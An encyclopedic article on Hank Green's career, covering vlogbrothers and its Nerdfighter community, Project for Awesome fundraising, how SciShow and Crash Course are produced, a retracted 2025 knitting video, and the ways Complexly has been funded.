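# Hank Green: his career from vlogbrothers to Complexly and science communication

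## Early work and the vlogbrothers audience

Hank Green (born 1980) is an American video maker, science communicator, novelist and entrepreneur. He has explained scientific findings and methods to non-specialists mostly on YouTube, as a host of the educational channels SciShow and Crash Course. He and his older brother, the novelist John Green, had more than 30 million subscribers across their channels in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and Hank had another eight million followers on TikTok. Complexly, the studio that makes the educational videos, grew out of a blog he started as a student.

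Green is also one of YouTube's longest-serving creators. The brothers' first channel, vlogbrothers, began in 2007 as a vlog (short for video blog), a series of informal videos in which someone talks to a camera about their life or whatever is on their mind. Its viewers became the first audience for the science programmes. According to Think with Google, Google's marketing publication, Green turned to them for support before SciShow had released any episodes. His career is of interest to science communication largely because he had a loyal audience before he made educational videos for it.

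### Websites, degrees and EcoGeek

Green grew up in Orlando, Florida, and was building websites before he had any scientific training. One early site, the Mars Exploration Page, had a modest readership around the time of NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission. Biographies date the page to 1994, but Green told the podcast host Anita Sharma, in *Hank Green*, that he first had a website with visitors in 1996 or 1997, which fits better with Pathfinder's landing in July 1997. Another site, IHateI4.com, described his dislike of Interstate 4, which runs through Orlando, and brought him coverage in the *Orlando Sentinel*.

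Green earned a bachelor's degree in biochemistry from Eckerd College in Florida in 2002, then a master's in environmental studies from the University of Montana. His thesis, "Of Both Worlds: How the Personal Computer and the Environmental Movement Change Everything", combined his interests in computers and the environment. So did his paid work, which included building websites for environmental nonprofits and the university.

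EcoGeek, a blog about technology that benefits the environment, began as a class project during Green's master's. It quickly outgrew the class and attracted the attention of *Time* magazine. Green also freelanced for outlets including *Scientific American* and *The New York Times*. He wrote regularly for the trivia magazine *Mental Floss* and co-wrote one of its books. He told Sharma that the blog "barely paid the bills", that his earlier sites had earned nothing, and that YouTube paid nothing when he started there. The company behind the blog, EcoGeek LLC, changed its name to Complexly in 2016.

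### Brotherhood 2.0

By the end of 2006, Green had been writing for strangers online for about ten years but had almost no experience with a camera. *About Hank and John Green* traces the vlogbrothers project to an email in which his brother John pointed out that they mostly kept in touch by text message and proposed that they make videos to each other for a year. The model was *the show with zefrank*, a web series by the comedian Ze Frank.

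The brothers called the project Brotherhood 2.0. From 1 January to 31 December 2007 they would send each other no letters, emails, instant messages or texts. Instead, they would take turns posting videos addressed to each other, one each weekday. Anyone could watch on YouTube or the project's own site. Viewers were in effect following a family correspondence, and a new instalment each weekday gave them reason to come back. In *Interview with Hank Green (vlogbrothers)*, Green told Lastufka that his New Year's Day video was the first he had ever edited, and that signing up to make one every other day for a year "was dumb".

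Some of Hank's videos were songs, and one of them brought the channel its audience. On 18 July 2007, three days before the last Harry Potter novel went on sale, he posted "Accio Deathly Hallows", a song about the book. ("Accio" is the series' summoning spell.) It was the first vlogbrothers video on YouTube's front page, which people, rather than an algorithm, curated at the time. About a million people had watched it by the time he spoke to Lastufka, but only "a tiny fraction" became regular viewers. Green said that those viewers told their friends and that the brothers felt pressure to make better videos, which brought in more people.

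The project brought the brothers closer, as they had intended. Before 2007 they had spoken by phone once or twice a year; afterwards, according to Hank's wife Katherine, they talked almost every day. In their 31 December video they announced that they would continue, and they later settled on two videos a week, John's on Tuesday and Hank's on Friday. In 2008 Craig Rubens, writing for the technology site GigaOM, found the Greens earnest but considered their vlog a nerdy knockoff of Ze Frank's.

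### How viewers became Nerdfighteria

Regular viewers soon began calling themselves Nerdfighters and their community Nerdfighteria. The name came from John misreading the title of an arcade game, *Aero Fighters*, as "Nerd Fighters". "Don't forget to be awesome", shortened to DFTBA, became a motto and later the name of a merchandise company. Nerdfighters were also supposed to reduce "world suck", which Hank defined as the amount of suck in the world.

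Jokes like these gave viewers a kind of membership, since only people who had been watching understood them, and viewers added to them. Wurst (2026) traces one in *Pizzamas*. In 2009 John posted a video in which he shaved in stages and briefly wore a thick moustache. A viewer, Valerie Barr, turned a still from it into a red poster with the word "Pizza" underneath. The brothers put the picture on a T-shirt in 2010, and fans drew their own versions. Since 2014 "Pizza John" has had an annual two-week festival, during which the brothers go back to posting every weekday and give the merchandise profits to charity. Barr later worked for DFTBA and now sits on the board of the Foundation to Decrease World Suck, the brothers' charity. More recently, fans have come to tease Hank with an online counter of the days since he last started a new project, which stood at 13 when YouTube interviewed him in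 2026.

The community also began meeting in person in 2008, when its first gathering drew nearly 100 people on three days' notice. That August, about 400 young adults filled a room at the Harold Washington Library in Chicago, and in November the brothers toured 17 cities, meeting viewers in public libraries and community centres. During the tour, Hank released *So Jokes*, an album of songs for Nerdfighters. Between meetings, people could talk on a website that he had set up after Brotherhood 2.0 ended and that volunteers later took over. By the end of 2008, Nerdfighters could get to know one another without going through the Greens.

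### The Project for Awesome

The community's largest joint effort is the Project for Awesome, an annual charity event. It began on 17 December 2007, when Nerdfighters posted more than 400 videos about charities at nearly the same time, all with the same preview image, and then left many comments on them to push them up YouTube's list of most discussed videos. The aim was to draw attention to the charities, and the organisers collected no money centrally until 2010.

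Today the event runs in stages, which Project for Awesome's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out:

1. Anyone may make a video about a registered charity and submit it, usually in late January or early February.
2. Viewers watch the videos and vote, with one vote per charity from each device.
3. The brothers and their guests host a 48-hour livestream in mid-February. Donors receive "perks" such as signed art or unreleased podcast episodes, and supporters who have given $500 or more in advance supply a fund that matches donations.
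4. Half the money goes to two standing partners, Save the Children and the medical charity Partners in Health. The other half goes to the charities that did best in the vote (30 of them in 2025), once the foundation's board and a panel of community members have approved the list.

The costs of perks, payment fees and part-time staff are deducted before the split. The foundation is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a type of US organisation that has no owners, pays no income tax and can receive tax-deductible gifts.

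| Event | Raised ($ million) |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | 0.14 |
| December 2011 | 0.07 |
| December 2012 | 0.48 |
| December 2013 | 0.87 |
| December 2014 | 1.23 |
| December 2015 | 1.55 |
| December 2016 | 2.15 |
| December 2017 | 2.03 |
| December 2018 | 1.64 |
| December 2019 | 1.43 |
| February 2021 | 2.37 |
| February 2022 | 3.24 |
| February 2023 | 3.07 |
| February 2024 | 3.53 |
| February 2025 | 3.74 |
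| February 2026 | 4.22 |

Donations jumped in 2012, when the organisers moved to the crowdfunding site Indiegogo and began offering perks on a large scale. Perks were only part of the reason. According to Tubefilter's *Vlogbrothers Raise $483,446 With Project For Awesome* (2012), people gave more than $86,000 outside Indiegogo, with no reward, which was more than the previous year's total. After three years of decline, the organisers moved the event from December to February, saying that December was too busy for everyone. As a result, they held no event in 2020.

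Matching money makes up a growing share of the Project for Awesome totals. The crowdfunding page brought in about 83% of the total in 2013 and about 63% in 2021. Good Good Good's *Hank & John Green raise $4.1 million in 2026 'Project For Awesome'* (2026) puts direct donations during the latest event at just over $1.8 million, or some 44% of the $4.13 million counted by then (the final figure was $4,216,082). The rest came from matching funds, including those of the two partner charities, though some of the matching money was also from viewers, who gave it in advance. Direct giving has still risen, from about $0.7 million in 2013 to $1.5 million in 2021 and $1.8 million in 2026.

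### Choosing a smaller audience

The channel passed one million subscribers in March 2013. Hank told Tubefilter (2013) that this felt "both completely normal and completely impossible". The second million took little more than a year. A film of John's novel *The Fault in Our Stars* reached cinemas in June 2014, and on June 23 the vlogbrothers page showed 2,179,466 subscribers. By mid-December the channel had more than 2.4 million.

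In his 2026 interview with YouTube, Green said the channel suddenly had "a very different audience", which reacted to the videos in ways the brothers had not expected. Some of these viewers suited the channel and some did not. The brothers decided that "we want the audience we want" and kept making videos for the people they had always made them for, where many creators would have made more of whatever the newcomers liked. At one point they spent about six months titling every video with a line from the Smash Mouth song "All Star", so new viewers could not tell from the title what a video was about. Green conceded that this is no way to get views, but he thought it was hilarious.

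This is a recollection from more than a decade later, and people tend to tidy up their reasons over time. But John was making much the same case in public two years after the film. In a speech at VidCon, the brothers' conference for online video, he said he wanted "an awesome audience", not a huge one (Tubefilter, 2016). Viewers who had once addressed him in comments as "you" now wrote about "John". The brothers sold one T-shirt for every 2,000 views in 2010, but only one for every 8,000 by 2016. This is weak evidence that loyal viewers were leaving, since the ratio would fall just as far if their number had held steady while casual viewing quadrupled. The Project for Awesome also took in eleven times as much in 2015 as in 2010, so the channel was hardly losing its loyal viewers. But John's numbers do suggest that most of the added views came from people with little attachment to the channel.

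Green doesn't estimate how many views the channel lost through this choice, and any estimate would be rough. On 23 June 2014, the six newest videos, all less than three weeks old, had 2.3 million views between them. In the thirty days to 17 May 2025, the entire catalogue of some 2,360 videos drew about 3.2 million, going by the daily counts in vidIQ's *vlogbrothers YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), although the channel had nearly 80% more subscribers by then. Views per subscriber have clearly fallen a long way. It is unclear how much of the drop resulted from the brothers' decision, because the film came out in June 2014 and many of those viewers might have left whatever the Greens did.

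He says they gained "a cohesive community", and he told YouTube that a video meant to deepen that relationship should not be judged by its view count. Asked whether this explains why the audience supports charity, he answered "Absolutely". The fundraising record partly supports this. The Project for Awesome's total rose from $3.24 million in 2022 to $3.74 million in 2025, even though monthly views were about 3 million in February 2022, according to Tubefilter (2022), and barely higher in May 2025. Matching money may account for some of the rise in donations.

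The other gain is freedom, because no large staff depends on vlogbrothers for wages. Green said a 30% fall in views would affect nothing except perhaps his ego. The channel has kept growing slowly, from 3.4 million subscribers in February 2022 to 3.89 million in May 2025. Listings in autumn 2026 showed 4.09 million subscribers and 1.1 billion total views.

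## SciShow, Crash Course and the Complexly studio

Dozens of people depend on the Greens' educational videos for their wages. The two main channels, SciShow and Crash Course, both began in January 2012 with grants from YouTube. The idea came from vlogbrothers, where some of the most popular videos explained a subject. In Popular Science's *How SciShow Explains The Science Of The World Around Us*, published around 2016, Green said that such videos took more work because "you need to try harder to make sure stuff is right". The brothers kept making them because they thought the videos did some good.

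### Single questions and whole subjects

Hank Green created SciShow, which started on 2 January 2012. Most of its videos answer a single question, such as why people tilt a glass when pouring beer, and viewers can watch them in any order. The channel also reports science news and makes longer episodes on harder subjects. Green was particularly fond of one of these, "The Science of Anti-Vaccination", about the psychology of people who oppose vaccines. He told Popular Science that it let the channel treat a culture-war topic as a scientific question.

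Crash Course teaches whole subjects in order. It opened on 26 January with John's series on world history, and Hank's series on biology followed four days later. The courses are at secondary school or early university level, and many follow the syllabus of an Advanced Placement (AP) course, a university-level class that American pupils can take at school. A full series usually has 40 to 50 episodes, each about ten minutes long. According to Marsh and Johnson (2020), in *Crash Course History of Science*, most episodes have the same plan: a hook, the main narrative, a few minutes of animation about one idea or person, and a preview of the next episode. Allison Marsh, a historian at the University of South Carolina, was the consultant for the history of science series, and Bethany Johnson was her teaching assistant.

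The two formats are prone to different mistakes. SciShow can choose its subjects freely, and its editor-in-chief, Blake de Pastino, thought the best ones had counter-intuitive answers. That makes for good videos, but it also encourages writers to make a subject sound more surprising than it is. Crash Course has to cover the dull parts of a subject too, and its main difficulty is fitting everything in.

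### From topic to finished episode

De Pastino told Popular Science that SciShow's topics came from viewers' comments, staff pitches and questions that occurred to him in daily life. The staff counted the scientific principles a viewer would need to follow the answer, and split the topic if there were too many. Two staff members did preliminary research or passed the idea to one of about 20 freelance writers. Filming usually came about a month after the assignment, but news episodes were scripted on Monday, filmed on Tuesday and released on Friday.

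According to its staff and advisers, Crash Course holds a meeting each year to choose the next year's subjects. In *The Simple Question the Producers of the Wildly Popular 'Crash Course' Ask*, Nicole Sweeney, then a producer, told Zipkin that the main consideration was what would be most useful to people. Every series has a consultant with a doctorate or equivalent expertise, who writes a syllabus and notes on what each episode should teach.

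This stage can be rushed. Marsh had two weeks before the scriptwriter started, so she based the 46 episodes on slides from her own introductory course and condensed each fifty-minute lecture into ten minutes of simple statements. She submitted her outline in January, and filming began in February. Crash Course Engineering took longer to plan. Its consultant was Lucas Landherr, who teaches chemical engineering at Northeastern University. Landherr and Sweeney (2020) report in *Work In Progress* that research for the outline took ten months, during which the team was already writing, filming and releasing episodes.

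A writer turns the notes into a script, a script editor revises it, and the consultant checks it. Marsh's comment on almost every paragraph was "It's more complex than that", and the team cut about half of every script. She also had to win an argument about what the series was for. At an early meeting, Green, the host, said he didn't want to include anything now known to be untrue, which would have ruled out most of the history of science. Marsh found him open to the idea that old theories had made sense to the people who held them.

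The host and producer then go through the script together. Sweeney said that a ten-minute episode took about an hour to film and four more to edit, and then went to the animators. For years an outside company, Thought Cafe, did the animation. The Greens had approached the company after it animated one of John's videos about American health care unprompted, according to a transcript on VoiceTube. Complexly took over the animation in 2025. The consultant reviews the episode again with its graphics, a sound team finishes it, and Sweeney's team uploads it. About a dozen people work on each episode over a few months.

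Teams have responded to viewers' comments in different ways. Marsh found that the team read the comments, added references when many people asked the same thing, and used some of the feedback in later episodes. The engineering team disregarded YouTube comments unless someone had found an error, and then it would post a correction. Viewers can also miss corrections. In GoTranscript's *Navigating Digital Information*, a transcript of a Crash Course episode, John Green thanks the "3.7 million" viewers who have pointed out that the Nile flows north. The team had already corrected that mistake in the video's annotations, which he guesses those viewers didn't read.

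The studio has withdrawn videos over worse mistakes. In October 2016 it took down the first two episodes of a human geography series within weeks of releasing them. John Green blamed factual mistakes and "too strident a tone", and said the team had rushed the work because it was short of staff and money. A new geography series didn't start until November 2020.

All of this comes from people describing particular series at particular times, and Complexly doesn't appear to have published a fact-checking standard or corrections policy. The gaps are larger for SciShow. It isn't clear what evidence a writer must supply, how often an outside specialist reads a script, or who decides whether to correct or remove a video. De Pastino doesn't mention anyone with a role like that of the Crash Course consultants, though SciShow may well ask experts for help without saying so.

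### From two hosts to a studio

For the first three years the brothers presented nearly everything on Crash Course, with John teaching the humanities and Hank the sciences. In 2015 a partnership with PBS Digital Studios, the online arm of the American public broadcaster, allowed the channel to run more series at once. John took most of that year off, while the astronomer Phil Plait taught astronomy and the video maker Craig Benzine taught US government. By 2026 Crash Course had more than 50 main series, and the brothers had hosted fewer than a third of them.

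New channels started in a similar way, usually built around someone other than Green. The Brain Scoop began after he visited the University of Montana's zoological museum and met Emily Graslie, a volunteer who was very good on camera. Within a year the Field Museum in Chicago had taken on her and the show.

| Show | Began | Subject | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brain Scoop | 2013 | Museum collections | The Field Museum bought the rights and made it until 2020; Graslie revived it independently in 2024 |
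| SciShow Space | 2014 | Astronomy and space exploration | Ended in 2023, with space topics returning to the main channel |
| SciShow Kids | 2015 | Science for young children | Stopped in late 2018 and returned in 2020 |
| SciShow Psych | 2017 | Psychology and neuroscience | Ended in 2022 |
| PBS Eons | 2017 | The history of life on Earth | Green was an early host, but others now present it |
| Journey to the Microcosmos | 2019 | Microscopic life, from the collection of James Weiss | Green narrated it, and Deboki Chakravarti joined him in 2021 |

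EcoGeek LLC, which had long outgrown the name of Green's old blog, became Complexly in October 2016. The new name was slow to catch on. Crash Course series made without PBS were not identified as Complexly productions until 2018. In *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos*, an interview given after the staff had passed 70, Green said that people knew the shows and often knew him or John, but probably didn't know Complexly. He also said the studio had shows with big audiences that neither brother hosted or worked on.

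Julie Walsh Smith became acting chief executive in September 2023 and later took the job permanently. Green had learned that year that he had Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *A Conversation With Hank Green* (2025), he described how the diagnosis had led him to explain the science of his treatment to his audience. The timing suggests that his illness contributed to the change, but a company of that size also had reason to want a full-time manager.

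Green stopped running the studio day to day but kept much of his on-screen work. He still hosts SciShow episodes, and in January 2025 he began a new series, Ask Hank Anything. He is also credited as a host and executive producer of Tangled Bank Studios' *SciShow Field Trips*, in which presenters interview experts where they work. He had hosted seven Crash Course series by April 2019 but didn't lead another on the main channel until January 2026, when he co-hosted one on scientific thinking with Sage Magee. He has been a director of Complexly since it became a nonprofit, a change that Tubefilter reported in February 2026.

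### Reach and learning

Complexly has produced more than 11,000 videos and has 5.5 billion views and 32 million subscribers on YouTube, according to its profile for the Sloan Film Summit. Crash Course had more than 17 million subscribers in March 2026, and SciShow had passed eight million by July 2025. Together the two channels account for roughly four-fifths of Complexly's subscribers and views. The subscriber totals overstate the number of people, since anyone who subscribes to both channels is counted twice.

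The engineering series was not assigned viewing, and the typical viewer sampled it without finishing. Its 46 episodes had about 5.3 million views by January 2020. The six introductory episodes averaged about 302,000 views each, while most of the later groups averaged 83,000 or fewer. The average viewing lasted 4 minutes 24 seconds, less than half an episode. Viewers stayed longest, for more than six and a half minutes, with an episode on why nobody can build a perfect engine. Landherr and Sweeney suspected that these viewers wanted help with its main topic, the second law of thermodynamics.

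Only 3.6% of the views came from people aged 13 to 17, the age group most Crash Course series are meant for, while 79% came from people aged 18 to 34. These figures cover only viewers who had signed in and given their age, so they would not include students watching in class on a teacher's account. Landherr and Sweeney did not treat any of this as evidence of learning, which they had not yet measured.

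Marsh and Johnson tried to measure it in the summer and autumn of 2019, when 317 students took Marsh's online course on science and technology in world history. Of the five sections, two got the main narrative from Crash Course videos and two from a textbook. Students in the fifth could choose, and most chose the videos nearly every time. All sections had the same assignments and historical documents to read, and students enrolled without knowing which materials they would get. In both terms, the video sections had higher mean and median marks on the final exam than the textbook sections.

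This is encouraging but weak evidence that the videos teach better than a book. Marsh and Johnson reported no marks and no significance test, so the difference could be tiny or due to chance, especially with only about 63 students per section. Marsh had also written the series' outline from her slides for this same course, so the videos suited it unusually well. The exam drew on questions that the students wrote themselves, and it is hard to know which material those favoured.

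The students' study habits may also explain the result. Some complained that they had to keep pausing and rewinding the videos to take notes, and Marsh and Johnson thought this repetition helped them remember the content. They had no similar information about the textbook sections. If the video students spent more time on the material, a second reading of the textbook might have helped the others as much. Marsh found the result convincing enough to make the textbook optional.

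Being able to rewind matters for younger pupils too. A review on World History Commons, a site for history teachers, calls John's world history series a perfect supplement for AP students but too fast to be a class's main source. It recommends playing the videos at three-quarters speed to make them much easier to follow. This is a reviewer's judgement, not a test, but it fits the South Carolina students' complaints and suggests that Marsh's result may not carry over to a classroom where everyone watches once, at the same speed.

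Neither the South Carolina comparison nor the engineering data covers SciShow. Its effects would be harder to test, because its videos answer unrelated questions and don't correspond to any course or exam. A fair test would have to ask viewers about what a particular video explained, preferably some weeks later, and compare their answers with those of people who hadn't seen it.

### The knitting video

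On 4 September 2025 SciShow released "Physicists Don't Understand Why Knitting Works", hosted by Green, who set out to explain why knitted fabric stretches and holds its shape. According to the Daily Dot's *A tremendous disservice*, the main explanation was that the stitches are "knots" that settle into low-energy states, and that the stretching of the fabric is like a ball rolling down a driveway. Green also said that knitting had developed largely through intuition and trial and error.

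Knitters quickly found mistakes in the video. It said that knitting makes fabric out of knots, but stitches are loops. It also showed woven shirts while Green talked about knitted ones, and labelled a picture of reverse stockinette, a common stitch pattern, as ordinary stockinette. Some viewers complained about a sock that they took for an ancient Egyptian one made by a different technique, but the Daily Dot reported that they had misidentified it.

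Many viewers' bigger objection was that the video seemed to treat a craft associated with women as simple until physicists took an interest. *SciShow Pulls Segment about Knitting After Complaints* (White, 2025), a report for a craft website, listed among the complaints the video's claim that "we" don't really know how knitting works. Knitters know very well how to make a fabric that does what they want, but physicists find it hard to calculate how a fabric will behave from its yarn and stitches.

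Crafters and manufacturers do struggle to predict the three-dimensional shapes that knitted fabric will take. Scientific American's *Knitting's Complex Shapes Explained in New Physics Model* reported on a mathematical model of how tension in the stitches bends flat fabric into these shapes. A commenter from a research group whose paper SciShow had cited said that nobody could yet accurately model how much a simple stockinette fabric would curl.

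The remark about trial and error may also have come from a respectable source. Lauren Niu, a physicist who took up knitting to study it, used nearly the same words in an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. She was talking about how people work with knitted fabric without a precise predictive science. It is unclear whether the scriptwriter had read the interview, but the video used the phrase to describe how the craft developed, and knitters heard it as a denial of the mathematics and skill involved.

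SciShow's first reply made things worse. A producer named Jess, who is a knitter, pinned a comment under the video. Knowledge Communicators' *Are Errors Acceptable in Science Communication?* (2025) quoted it at length. She acknowledged the mistakes but wrote that a mislabelled picture "doesn't invalidate the trustworthiness and value of the science lessons". The team had kept the word "knots" in places as a simple term for where two yarns touch. One viewer replied that a science video needing so many amendments should be taken down until it was correct. Another wondered how many other topics the channel had got wrong.

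Jess also mentioned that the script editor was a knitter, although most of the team were not. But two of the clearest mistakes were in the pictures, which a script editor might never see. On Crash Course, the consultant reviews the episode again once the graphics are in, and a knitter doing the same here would probably have caught both. The wording was a harder problem, because "knots" was a deliberate simplification and a check for factual errors might not have caught the tone.

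Green answered on TikTok on 16 September, more than a week after the criticism began. He said he had been reading comments and watching videos about knitting, which he now called "the tremendous, bonkers technology that it is". According to The Daily Dot's *I hope this makes sense*, he said he had delayed because he no longer ran SciShow day to day and it wouldn't feel right to take over from the team. In the caption, he apologized to "the knitting folks" and wrote that he hadn't wanted to "bulldoze a team of good people". Some viewers couldn't find an apology in the video itself, and others wanted him to address the charge of misogyny directly.

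His explanation was reasonable from a management standpoint but less satisfying to viewers, who had watched Green, not the script team, tell them that knitting was a mystery. SciShow has always relied on his relationship with its audience, which he can't easily hand over along with the job of running the channel.

Later in September SciShow removed the video. Sweeney, by then its executive producer, issued an apology, quoted in The Daily Dot's *We are really sorry*, that went well beyond the pinned comment. She accepted that some of the language fitted "a very long history of diminishing the work" of people who make textiles and that the video had lacked historical context. She said there were no immediate plans to remake it. Knitters took this much better, and one called it a model of how to retract something. *The Hank Green AI Controversy*, an August 2026 Plagiarism Today article about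 fans' anger at Green for using AI to prepare a video, recalled the episode.

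## How the work has been paid for

In 2026, YouTube advertising supplied only about a tenth of Complexly's revenue. The Greens have needed other money from the beginning, first because YouTube paid nothing when they joined and later because their educational videos cost more than advertising could cover. They have sold merchandise and conference tickets, taken grants, and asked viewers for monthly contributions. Several of these arrangements ended when another company changed its plans.

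### Merchandise and VidCon

Green and Alan Lastufka founded DFTBA Records in 2008 as a label for musicians who, like Green, had found their audience on YouTube. Lastufka said the aim was to get their music to as many people as possible. The company later moved from albums to merchandise, which it sells for the Greens and many other creators. Lastufka sold his entire stake in June 2014.

Merchandise income depends more on how attached viewers are than on how many there are. Vlogbrothers' T-shirt sales per view fell, which showed that a channel can't count on its merchandise sales growing along with its views.

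In 2010 the brothers started VidCon, a conference where online video makers could meet one another and their viewers. By 2017 it was drawing more than 30,000 guests to Anaheim, California, and was expanding to Europe and Australia. The media company Viacom bought it in February 2018 for an undisclosed price. According to Tubefilter's *It's Official* (2018), Green said Viacom would give his team "stability and resources". He also defended selling to a company that had sued YouTube, saying its current leaders were eager to work with online video makers.

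VidCon did less well under Viacom, which later became Paramount. Hale (2024), in *VidCon has (reportedly) been sold*, wrote that the company did little to develop the event while rival conferences emerged. Paramount reportedly sold it to the events company Informa that year, soon after VidCon had cancelled a planned event in Baltimore. Green seems to have done better from selling VidCon. In The Verge's February 2026 *Decoder* interview, *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos*, he said that giving up Complexly had cost him most of his net worth but that he was fine, because "I've sold another company". He didn't name the company, but VidCon is the most likely candidate.

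### From YouTube's grants to Subbable

The grants that started SciShow and Crash Course came from YouTube's Original Channel Initiative, which paid for new programming without taking ownership. Green believes YouTube regards the initiative as a failure. He told *Decoder* that it wasted its money on media companies but did very well with existing YouTubers, such as the comedy duo Rhett & Link. His examples were successes, including himself, so they are weak evidence of how the typical grant turned out.

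The money lasted about two years. By the summer of 2013 the brothers were speaking openly about Crash Course's financial difficulties, and in July they launched Subbable, a crowdfunding site, to replace the grants. Kickstarter, the best-known site of this kind, raised a single sum for a single project. A weekly show has to pay its staff every month, so the Greens built Subbable around monthly payments. It worked as follows, according to Tubefilter:

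1. A creator put a show on the site, and viewers subscribed for whatever amount they chose.
2. A meter showed how much more the show needed that month to keep running.
3. Every dollar a subscriber gave also added a dollar to their personal "perk bank".
4. The subscriber could spend this balance on rewards that the creator offered.

Someone paying $5 a month would have $50 to spend on perks after ten months. The perk bank gave people a reason to keep subscribing, since they could save for rewards they couldn't yet afford. The videos remained free to everyone. In the site's introductory video, Green argued that an internet paid for by advertising could measure only how many people saw something, not "how much those people care about it".

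Subbable had $30,000 in monthly subscriptions by 1 August, less than two weeks after its launch. Its trouble came from Amazon, which handled its payments and announced a change to its payment service in 2014. The old system was due to close in June 2015. Gutelle (2015) explained in *Patreon Acquires Subbable, Offers $100,000 In Matching Contributions* that Subbable would have had to rewrite its software and every subscriber would have had to authorise payments again. Many people keep making small monthly payments because they don't have to think about them, so asking every subscriber to renew at once would probably have lost Subbable many of them.

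Subbable had 12,464 subscribers at the time, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Crowdfunding Platform Patreon Acquires Video Subscription Service Subbable* (2015). Its 24 creators together earned more than $1 million a year from crowdfunding. If all of that came through Subbable, the average subscriber was giving about $7 a month.

The brothers sold the site to Patreon, a larger competitor, in March 2015. The creators asked their supporters to move to Patreon, which matched new pledges for 40 days, up to a total of $100,000. Jack Conte, Patreon's co-founder, didn't disclose the full price but told Gutelle that the matching money made up most of it, because Green wanted it that way. The Greens also received a small stake in Patreon, and Hank became an unpaid adviser.

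These terms were generous to the creators. At $1 million a year, 40 days of payments come to about $110,000, so even if the creators had lost half their money in the move, the match could have covered the loss for that period. But Patreon did not adopt the perk bank. It was then best known for letting fans pay for each new work, and Conte wanted to keep the product simple.

Green remained convinced that viewers would pay for something they could get for free. A few weeks after the sale, he published an essay on how creators could earn more per thousand views than advertisers would pay them. Tubefilter's *Hank Green Touts "Just Ask" As YouTube Community's Ideal Moneymaking Model* (2015) reported that his advice was to "just ask."

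### Advertising and TikTok's fund

YouTube gives creators 55% of the income from advertisements on their videos, so their earnings rise in proportion to what advertisers spend. Green has often praised this arrangement, though YouTube takes a larger cut of income from Shorts, its short vertical videos. Creators can also lose income when advertisers withdraw. Platformer's *How creator funds fall short for creators* pointed out that because YouTube attaches advertisements to particular videos, it has had to answer for what is in them, and advertisers have at times boycotted the platform.

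TikTok runs ads between videos, so no ad belongs to a particular creator. In 2020 it set up a Creator Fund, which paid out about $200 million in its first year. Green, who had joined TikTok in September 2019, praised the fund in the company's publicity for being easy to join and leave. In August 2020 he estimated that he was earning $700 a month from 20 million views, or 3.5 cents per thousand. The following April he announced that he would give his income from the fund, by then more than $35,000, to the First Nations Development Institute, a Native American nonprofit.

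His opinion of the fund had changed by January 2022, when he posted a video called "So... TikTok Sucks". Tubefilter's *Hank Green Has A Problem With TikTok's Creator Fund* (2022) summarizes his argument. The fund was fixed at $200 million a year, or about $550,000 a day, however much TikTok earned. Green thought that TikTok divided it according to how long people spent watching each creator. If total watch time doubled, each minute would be worth half as much, and a creator whose audience grew more slowly than the total would earn less while reaching more people. He said his own rate had fallen from 5 cents per thousand views in 2020 to 2.5 cents, although his audience had grown. The 5 cents doesn't match his estimate from August 2020, but the rate had fallen either way.

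Green then estimated what TikTok would pay if it shared its revenue as YouTube does. He had recently bought ads on TikTok at $3 to $6 per thousand showings, and a survey of his followers suggested that people saw one ad for every ten videos. A thousand video views would therefore earn TikTok 30 to 60 cents.

| | Cents per 1,000 video views |
|---|---|
| Creator Fund, Green's estimate in August 2020 | 3.5 |
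| Creator Fund, Green's rate in January 2022 | 2.5 |
| TikTok's advertising income, as Green estimated it | 30–60 |
| A 55% share of that income | 16.5–33 |

One advertising campaign and a survey of one creator's followers are weak evidence of how a whole platform makes money. Still, TikTok's income would have to be less than a sixth of Green's lower estimate for 2.5 cents to match the share YouTube pays. Platformer reported the sixfold gap as the difference between his actual earnings on the two sites, but his YouTube rate was much higher than 16 cents.

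The pool was also less fixed than Green made it sound, since TikTok had said it would put $1 billion into the US fund over three years. That would have raised the average to about $333 million a year. But TikTok would still have chosen the amount, which wasn't tied to advertising sales.

Other creators published their earnings after Green did. Engadget's *Why TikTok stars are criticizing its creator fund* reported that Jimmy Donaldson, who makes videos as MrBeast, had received just under $15,000 for what he guessed was more than a billion views. That comes to at most 1.5 cents per thousand views, though some of them may not have qualified for payment. TikTok didn't dispute the figures and replied that the fund was "one of many ways" to make money there. TikTok had raised its commitment to $2 billion by the time it ended the fund in 2023, but even creators with millions of monthly views told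 Fortune (2023) that the payments were paltry.

Complexly now depends much less on advertising. In his 2022 video, Green said that YouTube's programme supplied about a third of the company's revenue. In 2026 the share was a tenth. Both figures are rough and may not count the same things, but if they are close, Complexly's advertising income must have fallen unless its total revenue more than tripled in four years.

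### The Internet Creators Guild

Green had also tried to give creators more say in how companies treated them. He made a video explaining YouTube Red, a new paid subscription service, to creators who didn't understand what it meant for them, and came to think an organisation should do this work. In June 2016 he founded the Internet Creators Guild, a nonprofit that offered advice on contracts and spoke to platforms and journalists on creators' behalf. VidCon gave it $50,000, and members were to pay $60 a year, according to Tubefilter's *Hank Green Establishing 'Internet Creators Guild' Nonprofit To Champion The Creator Community* (2016). At that price, it would have needed more than 800 members to raise $50,000 a year.

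The guild closed in July 2019. Weiss (2019), in *Hank Green's Internet Creators Guild To Shutter*, reported the board's explanation that support had declined and it could see no "path to financial stability". Creators worked in too many fields for one body to represent them all. Platforms often insisted on keeping their talks with the guild confidential, so it couldn't show members what their dues had achieved. The creators with the biggest audiences, who had the most influence over platforms, often felt no need to join.

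While the guild was running, the video essayist Lindsay Ellis and the philosophy channel Philosophy Tube complained that it only raised awareness and wasn't accountable for helping its members. The guild denied that such criticism had caused its closure. That may be true, but members who never hear about confidential negotiations have little reason to think they took place, so the critics and the board could have been describing the same problem. The guild also couldn't bargain with the threat of a strike, which gives a union its strength, because YouTube would have had plenty of other videos to show if members had stopped posting.

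### Turning Complexly into a nonprofit

By 2025 Complexly was already receiving much of its money the way a charity does. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) put its philanthropic income that year at $4.8 million. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and PBS were among its supporters, and Arizona State University and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute paid for specific Crash Course projects. Patreon brought in about a tenth of revenue, mostly from people giving $5 or $10 a month. Complexly also sold silver Crash Course coins each year, some for thousands of dollars. Many buyers of the most expensive coins said they would like to give more but "felt a little weird" about donating to a business.

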